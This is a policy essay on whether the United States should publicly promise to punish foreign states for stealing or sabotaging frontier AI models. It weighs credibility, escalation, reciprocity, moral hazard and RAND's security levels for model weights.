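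Official statements about AI have focused on protecting it. In October 2024 President Biden's national security memorandum on AI made defending American AI against foreign spies a "top-tier intelligence priority", as Gekker and colleagues recount. This set a priority for American agencies but did not threaten anyone with punishment. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 warns about adversaries who free-ride on American innovation. The security measures described in the R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan* are defensive, such as a centre for sharing threat information and a ban on adversaries' hardware and software in AI infrastructure.

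In July 2025 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence act that would have required the Pentagon to write a strategy for using every kind of military operation to restore deterrence of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A congressional official told reporters that China was still carrying out such attacks, "so the deterrence is no longer working", according to Defense One's *SASC to Pentagon* (2025).

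The final act, which Trump signed that December, requires only a study. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the study is about how to raise the cost of cyberattacks on defence critical infrastructure and reduce the incentives for them. This infrastructure consists of the facilities and networks that the armed forces rely on, so the study could leave out most of what an AI developer does. Another part of the act deals with AI theft and sabotage by foreign states, but it orders the National Security Agency to write security guidance, which is denial rather than punishment. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of the bill for 2027 does not mention a cyber deterrence strategy.

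Allied declarations are general too. NATO has said since 2014 that a cyberattack could lead its members to invoke their mutual-defence clause, and that they would decide case by case. In principle this could cover a destructive attack on ASML, because the Netherlands is a member, but TSMC has no such protection because Taiwan is outside NATO. The clause applies only to armed attacks, and few governments would describe the theft of a chip design or an AI model that way.

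### A classified plan and a short public statement

Gekker and colleagues make the fullest proposal for a commitment about AI. They want the US government to write two documents. The main one would be a detailed, largely classified internal policy framework to guide the agencies that have to agree on a response. From this, officials would derive a shorter, deliberately less specific public declaration that gives foreign governments reason to expect consequences.

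The framework would cover theft of model weights, sabotage of infrastructure, attacks on the supply chain and coercion of AI staff, with harsher responses to greater harm. Gekker and colleagues do not say which response belongs to which act. They suggest that researchers outside government draft the principles first, to give officials a starting point. The table illustrates what such a draft might contain, using penalties the United States already has.

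| Hostile act | Initial response | Response to severe or repeated acts |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion of staff | Expel the officers involved, charge the recruiters | Sanction the front companies that paid or threatened staff |
| Attack through a supplier | Expose the hackers, seize their infrastructure | Joint sanctions with the supplier's home country |
| Theft of weights or research secrets | Sanction the hackers and their contractors | Put every company that uses the stolen material on the Entity List |
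| Sabotage of training or data centres | Sanction the agency responsible | Disable the hackers' own networks, or use force if the damage resembles that of a physical attack |

A real framework would also have to specify how sure officials must be before taking each step. A government might expel a diplomat on moderately strong evidence, because a mistake would do little harm, but it should be nearly certain before it attacks another country's network. Gekker and colleagues think that the United States usually identifies the culprit in major attacks but has more trouble proving it in public. They therefore want the framework to set out in advance how the United States will respond when the accused government denies responsibility.

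They also call for a review of the laws that allow each response, and a study of how particular adversaries would interpret different American statements. The hardest task would be getting the National Security Council, the State, Treasury, Commerce and Defense departments and the intelligence agencies to agree on one policy. No office is currently responsible for this. The reported dispute between the Justice Department and the Treasury over the Cloudhopper sanctions shows why a single policy matters. Agreeing on one would not remove the conflict between the departments' interests, but they would have to argue about it before an attack, when no particular trade deal was at risk.

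AI companies would also have duties under the framework. Gekker and colleagues do not list them, but they would have to include prompt reporting of break-ins, because the government cannot punish a theft it has not heard about. In return, the government would commit to helping companies that a foreign state threatens. Some companies might be reluctant to take part, since a chip supplier with large sales in China is unlikely to want to provide the evidence for sanctions against Beijing.

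Gekker and colleagues say they want only to change enough potential attackers' calculations to make attacks rarer and less severe, and they would consider partial success worthwhile.

### How strongly did the experts support it?

Irregular, an AI security company, produced the study with RAND. The researchers invited 30 experts to preliminary interviews, held five of these, and listed 60 possible projects. Fourteen people then attended a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. The participants added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Specialists later wrote the detailed proposals, drawing partly on their own research.

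The heading of the paper's section on the deterrence strategy ranks it tenth in importance, but the ranking tables put it first. The heading is probably a mistake, because the strategy has the highest score, 46.89, just ahead of sharing intelligence about threats with AI developers, at 46.75.

That lead depends on how the researchers converted the ratings. Before averaging them, they counted a 5 as 100 points, a 4 as 10, a 3 as 1, a 2 as 0 and a 1 as minus 10, to reflect the wording of the scale. The published averages and spreads imply that only nine of the 14 participants rated the deterrence strategy, with four giving it a 5, two a 4, two a 3 and one a 2. Twelve seem to have rated intelligence sharing, with five giving it a 5, six a 4 and one a 3. On the original scale, intelligence sharing would have led, with an average of 4.3 against 4.0. The deterrence strategy came first because a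 slightly larger share of its raters gave it a 5 (four of nine, against five of 12).

Participants also disagreed more about the deterrence strategy than about the average project. It did not make the top ten for cost-effectiveness, which accounts for the effort a project needs and how many others are already working on it. Several of these experts rated a deterrence strategy as extremely important, but their ratings are weak evidence that the field as a whole would put it first.

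The participants also judged a different idea from the one in the finished paper. Their list described a government clarifying its position on theft and sabotage, "e.g. committing to sanctions in response to model weight theft", which is more definite than the public statement the specialists later recommended.

Irregular sells security testing and could profit from several of the paper's other recommendations, as its authors disclose. The company has no obvious commercial interest in this one.

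### Whose problem is an attack on a private company?

Supporters' first reason for wanting a clear commitment is that private companies own the most capable AI models. A foreign government that sabotages a naval shipyard knows that it has attacked the American state, but governments have often treated the hacking of companies as a matter for the police. Gekker and colleagues think a rival could reasonably conclude that Washington would treat the theft of a frontier model the same way. A public statement that the government regards such a theft as a national security matter would make that conclusion less plausible.

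A clear commitment would help most if American officials already intend to respond strongly and foreign governments do not know it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state would gain 10 from stealing a model and lose 30 if punished, and that investigators have a 50 per cent chance of catching and correctly identifying it. If the state thinks Washington would then follow through only 20 per cent of the time, it expects a penalty of 3, which is less than the gain, and steals the model. If Washington would really follow through 80 per cent of the time, the expected penalty is 12, and a state that knew this would not steal the model. But if 20 per cent is the true figure, a declaration that suggests a higher one is a bluff.

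### The cost of improvising

Gekker and colleagues also argue that silence can leave the United States with the risk of escalation but none of the benefit of deterrence. A shocking theft or act of sabotage could force Washington to retaliate even though it had never made the threat that might have prevented the attack.

The Korean War is the classic example. In January 1950 Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, described an American defensive perimeter in Asia that left out South Korea. North Korea invaded in June, and the United States went to war to defend the South, which it had never clearly threatened to do. Historians disagree about how far the speech encouraged the invasion.

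The argument is weaker for espionage, because the United States has so often done little after discovering it. When hackers stole the government's personnel records, Washington did not escalate, so there was no escalation of the kind a declaration is supposed to prevent. Sabotage of a large data centre is more like the Korean case, because the damage would be public and a president would be under pressure to respond whatever the government had said before.

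Planning ahead has a further advantage, even if the planned responses are never announced. Officials who start discussing penalties only after an attack have to work out the law, the evidence and the economic risks at the same time, and may settle for whatever is quickest. Gekker and colleagues expect preparation to allow more measured responses, and say that none of this requires new technology. Baliga and colleagues' finding that committing in advance generally reduces attacks also supports planning ahead.

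### Helping allies to act together

The argument about allies comes mainly from Siebens and Pytlak, who wrote about cyberattacks in general. They want governments to agree on which acts are unacceptable, what evidence is enough to accuse a state and how to respond. They also recommend that each government publish its view of how international law applies to hacking, including when an operation amounts to a use of force, as France and Britain have done.

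Such agreements could help a good deal in the European Union, where a single government can block sanctions. Agreed rules on evidence might persuade governments that worry about blaming the wrong country. They would do less to persuade a government that accepts the evidence but fears losing trade with China.

An American declaration could make joint action easier if it covered allied companies. A promise to protect only American developers would exclude ASML and TSMC.

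### Is political resolve the real obstacle?

Siebens and Pytlak believe that effective deterrence in cyberspace depends mainly on political resolve. Companies can trace attacks and detect threats, but only governments can impose sanctions or retaliate diplomatically. They want each government to decide which acts it is trying to prevent and what it is willing to do about each. They then want it to publish red lines, which are acts that will bring a response, and enforce them.

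Supporters of a clear commitment take their model from law enforcement, where deterrence requires continual enforcement. Continued burglaries are not a reason to abandon the law against burglary, and a thief's fear of punishment depends on seeing other thieves punished. On this view, the effect of a declaration about AI would depend on how regularly Washington imposed penalties afterwards.

American experience gives them some support. In 2017 President Trump ordered his officials to develop options for deterring adversaries in cyberspace. The resulting report aimed for a continued absence of cyberattacks serious enough to count as a use of force, and a substantial, lasting reduction in less serious ones. Siebens and Pytlak take the persistence of lesser attacks as a sign that governments never applied deterrence fully or consistently. This persistence does not prove their point, since the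 attacks might also have continued under a consistent policy. But Washington's reported decision to shelve sanctions over Salt Typhoon is the kind of failure they have in mind.

If the obstacle is a lack of resolve, a declaration may not help, because a government that is unwilling to punish can publish a red line and then ignore it. A declaration can make inaction more embarrassing, and it can help officials who favour a penalty argue against colleagues who want to protect a trade deal. Those pressures probably would not outweigh the threat of losing rare earth supplies.

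Microsoft, a frequent target of state hackers, paid for the study and would benefit if governments did more to punish such hackers. Besides harsher punishment, Siebens and Pytlak want better defences, lawful and proportionate responses, and a commitment by governments not to attack civilian infrastructure. They tested their arguments at private meetings in Brussels, Bangkok and Washington, and in interviews with American and European specialists.

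### A call to go on offence

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of the first Trump administration, uses more aggressive language. In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, Mahmood (2026) writes for the institute that the government "must go on offense to counter and deter" what he regards as a coordinated Chinese campaign. He warns that Chinese operatives could secretly corrupt an American model's training data to make the model serve Beijing, and that the model could do enormous damage if the armed forces then adopted it.

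Most of his recommendations are deterrence by denial, and none includes a penalty. He proposes that the government and AI companies share information and best practices against distillation, that Congress protect employees who report security flaws, and that the Pentagon set minimum security standards for every AI developer. He also wants the National Security Agency to test companies' defences with simulated attacks, and American intelligence agencies to produce a formal assessment of Chinese AI.

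The intelligence assessment could still make punishment easier. It would examine how far the Chinese state supports theft by Chinese companies, which Washington needs to know before deciding whether to penalise a company, a ministry or both. Mahmood treats the answer as largely known. He writes that a jury convicted Linwei Ding of collaborating with Chinese intelligence officers, but that overstates the jury's verdict, and a judge later threw out the espionage convictions.

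### Fixed red lines or deliberate ambiguity?

A government can be clear or vague about two separate things: which acts it forbids, and what it will do in response. At one extreme it fixes both. An American declaration of that kind might read:

> If a foreign government steals the weights of an AI model that cost more than $100 million to train in the United States, or damages the computers training such a model, the United States will freeze the assets of the agency that carried out the attack. It will do so within 90 days of identifying the government responsible. It will also place every organisation that uses the stolen model on the Entity List. These penalties will last at least five years.

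At the other extreme, the government makes clear that it cares and leaves the rest open:

> The United States regards the security of its leading AI developers, their staff and their suppliers as a vital national interest. It will hold foreign governments responsible for hostile acts against them and will respond at a time and in a manner of its choosing.

The difference shows when the two texts meet particular cases.

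| Case | Fixed declaration | Ambiguous declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers copy training methods but no weights | Not covered | May be covered |
| Hackers steal chip designs from TSMC | Not covered | May be covered |
| A contractor steals weights, with no proof of state orders | Not covered | Washington decides |
| A state steals weights during sensitive trade talks | Washington must act within 90 days or openly break its word | Washington can delay without openly breaking its word |
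| An attacker tries to work out the penalty in advance | It can read most of it | It has to guess |

Libicki sees leaders tempted by aggression as optimistic, and the fixed text leaves less room for that optimism. A 90-day deadline also lets Congress, allies and potential attackers see whether Washington has kept its promise.

The weakness of a clear commitment is that somebody has to decide beforehand what it covers. A limit based on training cost would leave out a cheaper model that happened to be very good at hacking, and any limit would soon be out of date. Research secrets are also much harder than model weights to define in a sentence. Because the ambiguous text covers everything, it avoids these gaps but leaves a foreign intelligence service with little idea whether Washington would treat the theft of a few emails differently from the theft of a model.

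None of the main proposals is at either extreme. Siebens and Pytlak come closest to fixed red lines. They want governments to name the actors, acts and thresholds that concern them, but would let each government choose the penalty. Gekker and colleagues are in the middle, because they want some public red lines but think the United States should not disclose its exact responses. The March 2026 cyber strategy is close to the ambiguous end, and it is vaguer about AI companies than the second sample. Mahmood is not on the scale because he does not propose a threat.

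A middle version could combine the first sample's forbidden acts with the second's open-ended response. The attacker would then know when it had crossed the line, and Washington could fit the penalty to the case. However, most of the precision that Gekker and colleagues call for would be in a classified document that foreign governments cannot read. Until the United States had punished someone under the policy, an attacker would have to infer the classified part from how Washington responded to earlier thefts.

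## What could go wrong with promising punishment?

Gekker and colleagues want the United States to adopt a deterrence strategy for AI, but describe ways it could backfire. Rigid public commitments could leave officials with too few options or push them to escalate, and calling AI assets strategic could attract the attackers the United States wants to deter. Critics doubt that threatening state hackers helps at all.

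### Broken promises

A government that threatens punishment and then does nothing shows its rivals that they can ignore its threats. Goldsmith and Williams (2018) made a similar argument about criminal charges in *The Failure of the United States’ Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*, a week after prosecutors charged the Cloudhopper hackers. According to a later Lawfare article, they thought that charges which do nothing to redress the hacking may look like weakness and defeat their own purpose. In 2020, the United States charged four members of the Chinese army with hacking the credit agency Equifax. Williams, in Brookings' *The dubious strategy of indicting the Chinese Equifax hackers*, called the charges on their own a "hopelessly anemic" response to one of the largest thefts of personal data on record.

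Even a threat that works can lead rivals to expect weak punishment. A Lawfare commentary on the 2015 pledge argues that, whether or not the pledge slowed Chinese theft, rivals learned from it that a country could hack the United States for years and face nothing worse than unenforceable charges and the threat of sanctions.

AI makes the problem harder because the benefit to a state of stealing a model may outweigh any penalty Washington would impose. Siebens and Pytlak, who want tougher enforcement, concede that policymakers often refuse to accept the consequences of penalties severe enough to matter. Voters may be reluctant too. The Washington Post reported on a survey of about 1,000 people, many of whom would not support digital retaliation even for a cyberattack as damaging as an air strike. That finding matters less for sanctions, which require much less from the public.

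The best reply is that a government also loses credibility by staying silent and doing nothing. Siebens and Pytlak argue that attackers who see no clear line keep probing until they provoke a response. An invented example shows what a government gains by making a promise and loses by breaking it. Suppose a rival thinks there is an even chance that Washington is resolute. An irresolute government punishes 10 per cent of thefts, whether or not it has promised to. A resolute one punishes 50 per cent if it has made no promise and 80 per cent if it has promised publicly.

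| The rival's estimate of the chance of punishment | No promise | Public promise |
|---|---|---|
| Before any theft | 30% | 45% |
| After one unpunished theft | 24% | 23% |
| After one punished theft | 43% | 72% |

In this example, the promise raises the rival's estimate from 30 to 45 per cent. If Washington then fails to punish a theft, the estimate falls to about where it would have been without a promise, so breaking the promise mainly erases the gain from making it. Keeping the promise once does more good than breaking it does harm, though the harm would be greater if rivals also began to doubt American threats on other subjects, such as the defence of Taiwan.

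Washington could avoid bluffing by promising only penalties it would impose even during trade talks, such as charges against hackers and sanctions on their contractors. However, those penalties are the least likely to outweigh the value of a frontier model. Threatening them may still discourage a state that has little to gain from phishing a developer's staff, but it won't stop one that believes AI will decide the balance of power.

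### Retaliation and escalation

Punishment could also lead to a conflict that neither side wanted. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) describes one way this could happen between the United States and China. Preparing a destructive attack looks much like spying, so a government that finds an intruder during a crisis might use force to stop an attack that nobody had ordered. If the United States had publicly promised a severe response to the sabotage of AI data centres, its officials would be under even more pressure to assume that an intruder was preparing an attack.

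History is more reassuring. In a Cato Institute paper, Valeriano and Jensen examined 272 documented cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. Only 89, about a third, drew a retaliatory cyberattack within a year, and 54 of those responses were minor, such as the defacement of a website. Of the other 35 cases, 25 involved American responses to repeated Russian and Chinese hacking. Espionage seldom led to escalation. RUSI also notes that states have been reluctant to answer a cyberattack with economic or military measures. interface's *Cyber red flags* describes cyber operations as "pressure relief", a limited way to respond without making the underlying dispute worse.

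How much escalation researchers find depends partly on what they count as escalation. In *Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation*, Arfaoui, Engebretson and Harrath (2026) used a measure that includes hacking campaigns well below the level of armed conflict. They classified 33 cases as escalatory, 15 as not escalatory and another six as ineligible. Studies that look only for military crises find much less escalation. Both results fit Healey and Singh's assessment in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation* (2025) that conflict has steadily intensified within cyberspace but has not yet spread beyond it.

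Healey and Singh think this restraint may not last. Major cyber powers have generally avoided war with each other since the Cold War, so hackers have rarely operated during a great-power crisis. They also warn that if the response to an attack comes years later, the punished country may not connect it with anything it did and may treat it as a new provocation. American penalties are often slow, as the sanctions on Linwei Ding's startup were.

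An experiment suggests how soldiers might react to an attack that the culprit can deny. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) asked 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to imagine an attack in Somalia with 12 casualties, including four American soldiers. They varied whether it was a cyberattack or an armed attack, and whether the attacker was the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran or insurgents with no named sponsor. Each cadet then chose a response from a list ranging from doing nothing to attacking a state with physical force.

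About 41 per cent of the cadets who read about a cyberattack chose to escalate, compared with 5 per cent of those who read about an armed attack. The study's design explains some of this gap, because no option on the list was more severe than an armed attack by a state. To check for this, Sukin and Hedgecock compared the cadets' choices with random ones. After a cyberattack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, 54 per cent of cadets escalated, compared with the 43 per cent expected if they had chosen at random.

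Deniability also made the responses milder. When the Iranian army had carried out the attack, 27 per cent of cadets wanted to use physical force against Iran, but only 7 per cent did when the attackers were insurgents known to have Iranian support. Still, a third of those who read about a cyberattack wanted to respond with physical force. People were hurt in this scenario, so the result is more relevant to sabotaging a data centre than to stealing a model. Cadets also tend to be more hawkish than civilians and don't make national policy.

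The war with Iran is a small real-world test. EuRepoC's *Cyber Conflict Briefing* (2026), which uses the European database of cyber incidents, records 45 operations against the United States in the first quarter of the year, not measurably different from the long-term average. But the war began on 28 February, so only the last month of the quarter could show its effect, and some attacks take much longer to become known.

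All this makes a war over sanctions for a stolen model look unlikely. But most of the evidence comes from years when governments punished hackers lightly, so it cannot show how rivals would respond to a tougher policy. Valeriano and Jensen likewise thought that the more aggressive approach US Cyber Command adopted in 2018 could itself end the restraint they had found. They also doubted that hacking back would achieve much. Only 11 of the 272 operations won a temporary political concession, and in each case the attacker had also used other means, such as diplomacy or sanctions.

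In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, published in The National Interest, Baliga and his co-authors again recommend holding back when the evidence is weak. This would reduce the risk of punishing the wrong country, but it would not prevent a correctly identified attacker from retaliating. China can do so without starting a war, by restricting exports of rare earths.

### America spies too

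If Washington promised to punish spying on AI companies, other governments would expect it to follow the same rule. When prosecutors charged Chinese army hackers in 2014, *The Continued Belief in Unicorn Cyber Deterrence*, a post on the blog emptywheel, objected that stealing information to help in trade disputes is "something the NSA does all the time". Two months before those charges, newspapers had reported, based on documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the agency had broken into the servers of Huawei, a private company that now makes some of China's most important AI chips.

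The United States answers with the distinction behind the 2015 pledge, that a government may spy to protect its security but not to give its companies an advantage. A South China Morning Post article about the Cloudhopper charges described the American aim more broadly, as a norm against state-backed espionage on private companies. The Huawei operation would have violated that broader norm.

AI blurs the distinction between spying for national security and stealing to help companies, because one set of weights can serve both purposes. Gekker and colleagues note that militaries and intelligence agencies can repurpose abilities developed for civilians. If China's Ministry of State Security stole a model for its own hackers and later shared it with a Chinese company, a single theft would count as both. According to Lawfare's commentary, the 2015 pledge did not cover theft that helped a country's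 companies if the government had not intended it to. Investigators might be able to prove that China had the model but not why it took it.

China has also been making accusations. OODA Loop's *What Is Our China Cyber Indictment Endgame* reports that a Chinese company accused the CIA of 11 years of cyber-espionage and named one person it thought was involved. The Chinese government had not brought charges then, but it has since moved in that direction. In April 2025 police in Harbin announced that they were seeking three alleged NSA employees over cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games. That October the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the centre that keeps China's standard time. Officers named by either side can safely visit fewer countries.

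Some American strategists want their government to do more of what a deterrence policy would forbid. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) recommends that states improve their ability to disable rivals' AI projects through cyberattacks. It also suggests gathering information about those projects and their scientists' professional activities. According to interface, American and British officials have said they will carry out more offensive cyber operations. If the US government followed the paper's advice, it would be hacking Chinese laboratories while threatening to punish China for hacking American ones.

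Governments have always prosecuted foreign spies while employing their own. China does not expect the United States to tolerate Chinese espionage just because both countries spy. A penalty can hurt even if the government imposing it is a hypocrite, but that doesn't make governments much more likely to impose one. Siebens and Pytlak think governments hold back because they fear similar penalties for their own spying. *Shape or Deter Cyber Espionage*, by a British government analyst writing in the CIA's journal, describes hacking as the natural evolution of intelligence gathering and asks whether threats or defences are likely to reduce it significantly when the target is national security.

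A better reply is to forbid only acts that the United States can do without. It has little reason to steal the weights of leading Chinese models, because Chinese companies publish many of them. It has much more reason to learn what those companies are planning and what their unreleased models can do. The United States would therefore lose little from a rule against taking weights, but a great deal from a general rule against spying on AI laboratories. China would notice that the narrower rule favored the country with more to protect, and might reject it for that reason.

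A rule that applies to both sides would make more sense for sabotage. Siebens and Pytlak suggest that governments that declare offensive capabilities should also promise not to use them to attack critical infrastructure or compromise supply chains. If the United States made that promise, it would have to give up some of the options that Hendrycks and colleagues want it to develop.

The objection is therefore convincing against a promise to punish all spying on AI companies, but much weaker against a narrow promise to punish sabotage or the theft of model weights, provided that Washington is willing to follow the same rule.

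### Drawing attention to the laboratories

Gekker and colleagues themselves warn that a declaration labelling AI assets as strategic could signal how valuable and vulnerable they are. Iran showed in 2026 that a state at war may regard such assets as worthwhile targets.

On 1 March Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* calls the attacks the first use of physical weapons against public cloud infrastructure. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that banking, payment and ride-hailing services across the Gulf were disrupted for more than 24 hours. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that analysts think the attacks reflected AI's growing strategic role.

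Iran then threatened AI companies by name. On 31 March its Revolutionary Guards declared 18 American firms, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, "legitimate targets", according to The Next Web's *Iran’s Revolutionary Guards just named 18 US tech firms as military targets* (2026). Three days later a general in the Guards released a video with satellite images of OpenAI's $30 billion Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi. He threatened to strike it if the United States carried out President Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants. Small Wars Journal cites a count of 29 technology sites on Iran's expanded target list.

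However, Iran did not need an American deterrence declaration to choose these targets. RUSI suggests that Iran wanted to scare investors away from the Gulf, disrupt daily life and perhaps learn what the data centres did for the American and Israeli armed forces. Anyone could already see that the buildings were large and valuable, and that their owners had military contracts. Foreign intelligence services are similarly unlikely to need a White House statement to learn that OpenAI is important.

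The danger is greater for small suppliers. If the US government published a list of firms whose loss would hold back American AI, spies could learn of specialised parts makers they had never heard of. The government can avoid this by publicly describing the categories of company it protects and keeping the names secret.

A declaration also would not by itself make a data centre a lawful target in war. RUSI explains that under international law this depends on whether the armed forces use it and whether the military gain from attacking it would exceed the harm to civilians. Closer ties between AI companies and the Pentagon could therefore expose the companies to attack more than a promise to defend them would.

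A more serious concern is the security dilemma, in which one state's protective measures look threatening to another, which responds in kind. China might see an American promise to protect AI laboratories, together with stronger defences around them, as preparation for taking a decisive lead.

Some strategists think it is useful for AI projects to be vulnerable to sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a possible future in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects so that nobody builds a dangerously powerful system. The threats range from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call a version of this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. It remains stable only if each country can see what the others are building and can stop them.

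A promise meant to deter sabotage by punishing it would work against mutual malfunction, which depends on sabotage remaining a real possibility. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even a rumour that one side is fortifying its data centres could make the other fear that its rival was about to take a dangerous risk.

One objection is that threatening to sabotage AI projects could itself lead to escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls this a substantive downside of such threats. The states involved have to share some basic beliefs about AI and about how far each side will go, and someone may always fail to understand the arrangement. The paper adds that an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of escalation. A government would therefore still face that risk if it gave up protecting its laboratories.

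A promise to punish only attackers is less threatening than one that also aims to hold China back. But as long as Washington restricts access to computing power for Chinese companies that have attacked nobody, Beijing has reason to see the promise and the restrictions as one policy, and careful wording can do little to change that.

### Who would pay for security?

AI companies may spend less on security if they expect the government to deter hackers. Economists call this moral hazard, and it is a familiar problem with insurance. Nobody appears to have developed this objection in detail for AI companies or fully answered it. The main sources only touch on it. Gekker and colleagues briefly call for defining what companies would owe in return for protection, and RUSI asks what duties, if any, the owners of protected data centres should have.

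A threat of punishment can reduce how much a company spends on security, although it is weaker than insurance because it does not compensate the company after a theft. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a 20 per cent chance each year of having a model stolen and would lose 100 if that happened. An upgrade costing 8 would halve the chance to 10 per cent, saving 10 on average, so the company buys it. Now suppose an American threat deters half of all attempts, so the chance is 10 per cent without the upgrade. The upgrade would then cut the chance to 5 per cent and save only 5 on average, which is less than it costs, so the company does not buy it.

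The chance of theft is then 10 per cent, the same as before the government made its threat. The company has saved 8, but the country is no safer. If the theft would cost the country as a whole 300, the upgrade would still have been worth buying, because it would have reduced the expected loss by 15 for a price of 8. AI companies already have too little incentive to prevent theft, because they don't bear all of the harm. A developer whose weights end up on an isolated computer in a Chinese ministry may not lose any customers, while the US government could face a much more capable opponent.

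The obvious solution is to make companies meet security standards in return for protection, much as governments supervise the banks whose deposits they guarantee. Washington would need to enforce these standards through fines or conditions in government contracts. If it instead refused to punish attacks on careless companies, foreign spies would know which companies to attack. The standards would also have to require more than companies buy for themselves because, as Gekker and colleagues recognise, some defences cost more than a single firm can justify commercially.

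This objection is more about the terms of a guarantee than the threat itself. Washington still needs to answer it before making a promise, because companies will have less reason to accept new duties once they have protection.

### Acts just below the line

Once a government says exactly what it will punish, rivals also know what they can probably get away with. Supporters of strategic ambiguity therefore want governments to leave their thresholds unstated, because they believe an attacker who doesn't know what will bring retaliation will be more careful. According to Sukin and Hedgecock, a victim that backs down after a deniable attack may also signal that the attacker can act freely below a certain threshold.

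A threat to punish only certain acts could leave a good deal of useful spying unpunished. If Washington threatened to punish only the theft of complete model weights, a foreign intelligence service could still steal training methods, recruit engineers or query models through false customer accounts. It could also enter a developer's network and wait, without copying anything.

Siebens and Pytlak reply that ambiguity has the same effect. Without a clear line, hackers look for one by trying slightly more serious acts until somebody responds. Ambiguity also does little to prevent the particular acts a government most wants to stop, and it raises the risk that an attacker will go too far by mistake.

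The pattern of state hacking fits both arguments. Participants at the meetings Siebens and Pytlak held noted that less serious cyberattacks are numerous and the most severe ones are fewer. States may be avoiding the worst attacks because they fear the consequences, even though governments have seldom said exactly where the threshold for punishment lies. But this ambiguity has not prevented constant hacking below the threshold.

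A threat can also succeed by moving attackers to less harmful hacks that fall below the line for punishment. If it persuaded a foreign intelligence service to read a company's emails instead of stealing its best model, the United States would usually be better off. The benefit disappears if many small thefts add up to the same loss, which could happen if hackers collected a developer's training methods one document at a time.

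A government can reduce this problem by treating a long campaign as a single act. Siebens and Pytlak say that analysts already focus less on individual incidents and more on the combined effect of hacking campaigns. The government could declare automatic penalties for a few grave acts and reserve the right to respond to persistent lesser ones. Other states would then know which acts bring automatic penalties, but not whether lesser ones would be punished.

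### Which objections would remain after careful drafting?

Four of the problems come largely from bad drafting. Washington can avoid bluffing by promising only what it is prepared to do. It can also keep the names of vulnerable suppliers secret, require the companies it protects to take security measures, and count repeated small intrusions together.

The other objections apply to any serious threat. However well officials word the warning, it will not deter a state that values a stolen model more than it fears any penalty the United States would impose. China can retaliate against a justified and proportionate sanction as easily as against a reckless one. It may also see the protection of American laboratories as part of an American attempt to stay ahead, whatever Washington says. The reciprocity objection belongs in both groups, because a narrow rule can spare the United States from charges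 of hypocrisy over sabotage, but no wording can reconcile a ban on all spying with American agencies' own spying.

Some of the remedies also conflict. A rule narrow enough for the United States to obey leaves more activity unpunished. Penalties mild enough to impose during a trade dispute are more credible, but a thief would also be more willing to accept them in exchange for a valuable model.

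## Would better defences, counter-operations or mutual restraint do more than threats?

A government can also protect AI developers without threatening punishment, by helping them strengthen their defences, disrupting hackers before they strike, or negotiating limits with other states. Some strategists also expect rival states to restrain each other because each can sabotage the other's AI projects.

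### RAND's five security levels

For its 2024 study of model weights, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from password guessing to a military takeover. It estimated which attackers could carry out each one and described five levels of security, each including all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
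| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same trick on everyone | Commercial security products, login with more than a password |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disloyal employees | Few copies of the weights, access only through restricted software, two independent layers of security |
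| 4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence services | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for deterring states. Eight of the 38 attack methods were probably beyond the attackers that the first three levels cover, but within reach of a capable state. A company could therefore be well protected against criminals and have no defence against these eight. RAND also estimated that leading intelligence services can carry out the standard operations covered by level 4 more than 100 times a year, but that even the most capable states carry out only a handful of top-priority ones. To steal a model from a developer at level 4, a foreign service would have to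 use one of those few operations, leaving fewer for other targets.

Hardware that limits how fast data can leave a building would slow the theft of a model's weights. If the weights take up two terabytes and the only connection out carries one megabit per second, copying them would take about 185 days, even for an intruder with full control of the computers inside. By then the developer would probably have noticed the traffic or replaced the model. RAND's experts disagreed about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it would fail to stop thieves and would severely hamper legitimate work.

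They disagreed even more about the top of the scale. Some believed the level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others claimed no system could seriously obstruct a top-priority state operation. A level is therefore an informed estimate, not a guarantee, of which attackers would be kept out. It also covers only the theft of weights, so a company with a high rating could still be easy to sabotage.

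### The developers' current level

The December 2026 reports that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 came from two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify them, according to Daily Sabah. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, made the same judgment on the record. She said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", quoted in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026).

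Anthropic acknowledged in its August risk report that its security was not good enough against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced techniques, and said that no leading developer had reached the level required. It had never promised to stop such hackers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the company's security standard, which covers criminals, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. The standard does not cover states that develop a new method to break into one particular target, which is how a serious attempt on a frontier model would probably begin.

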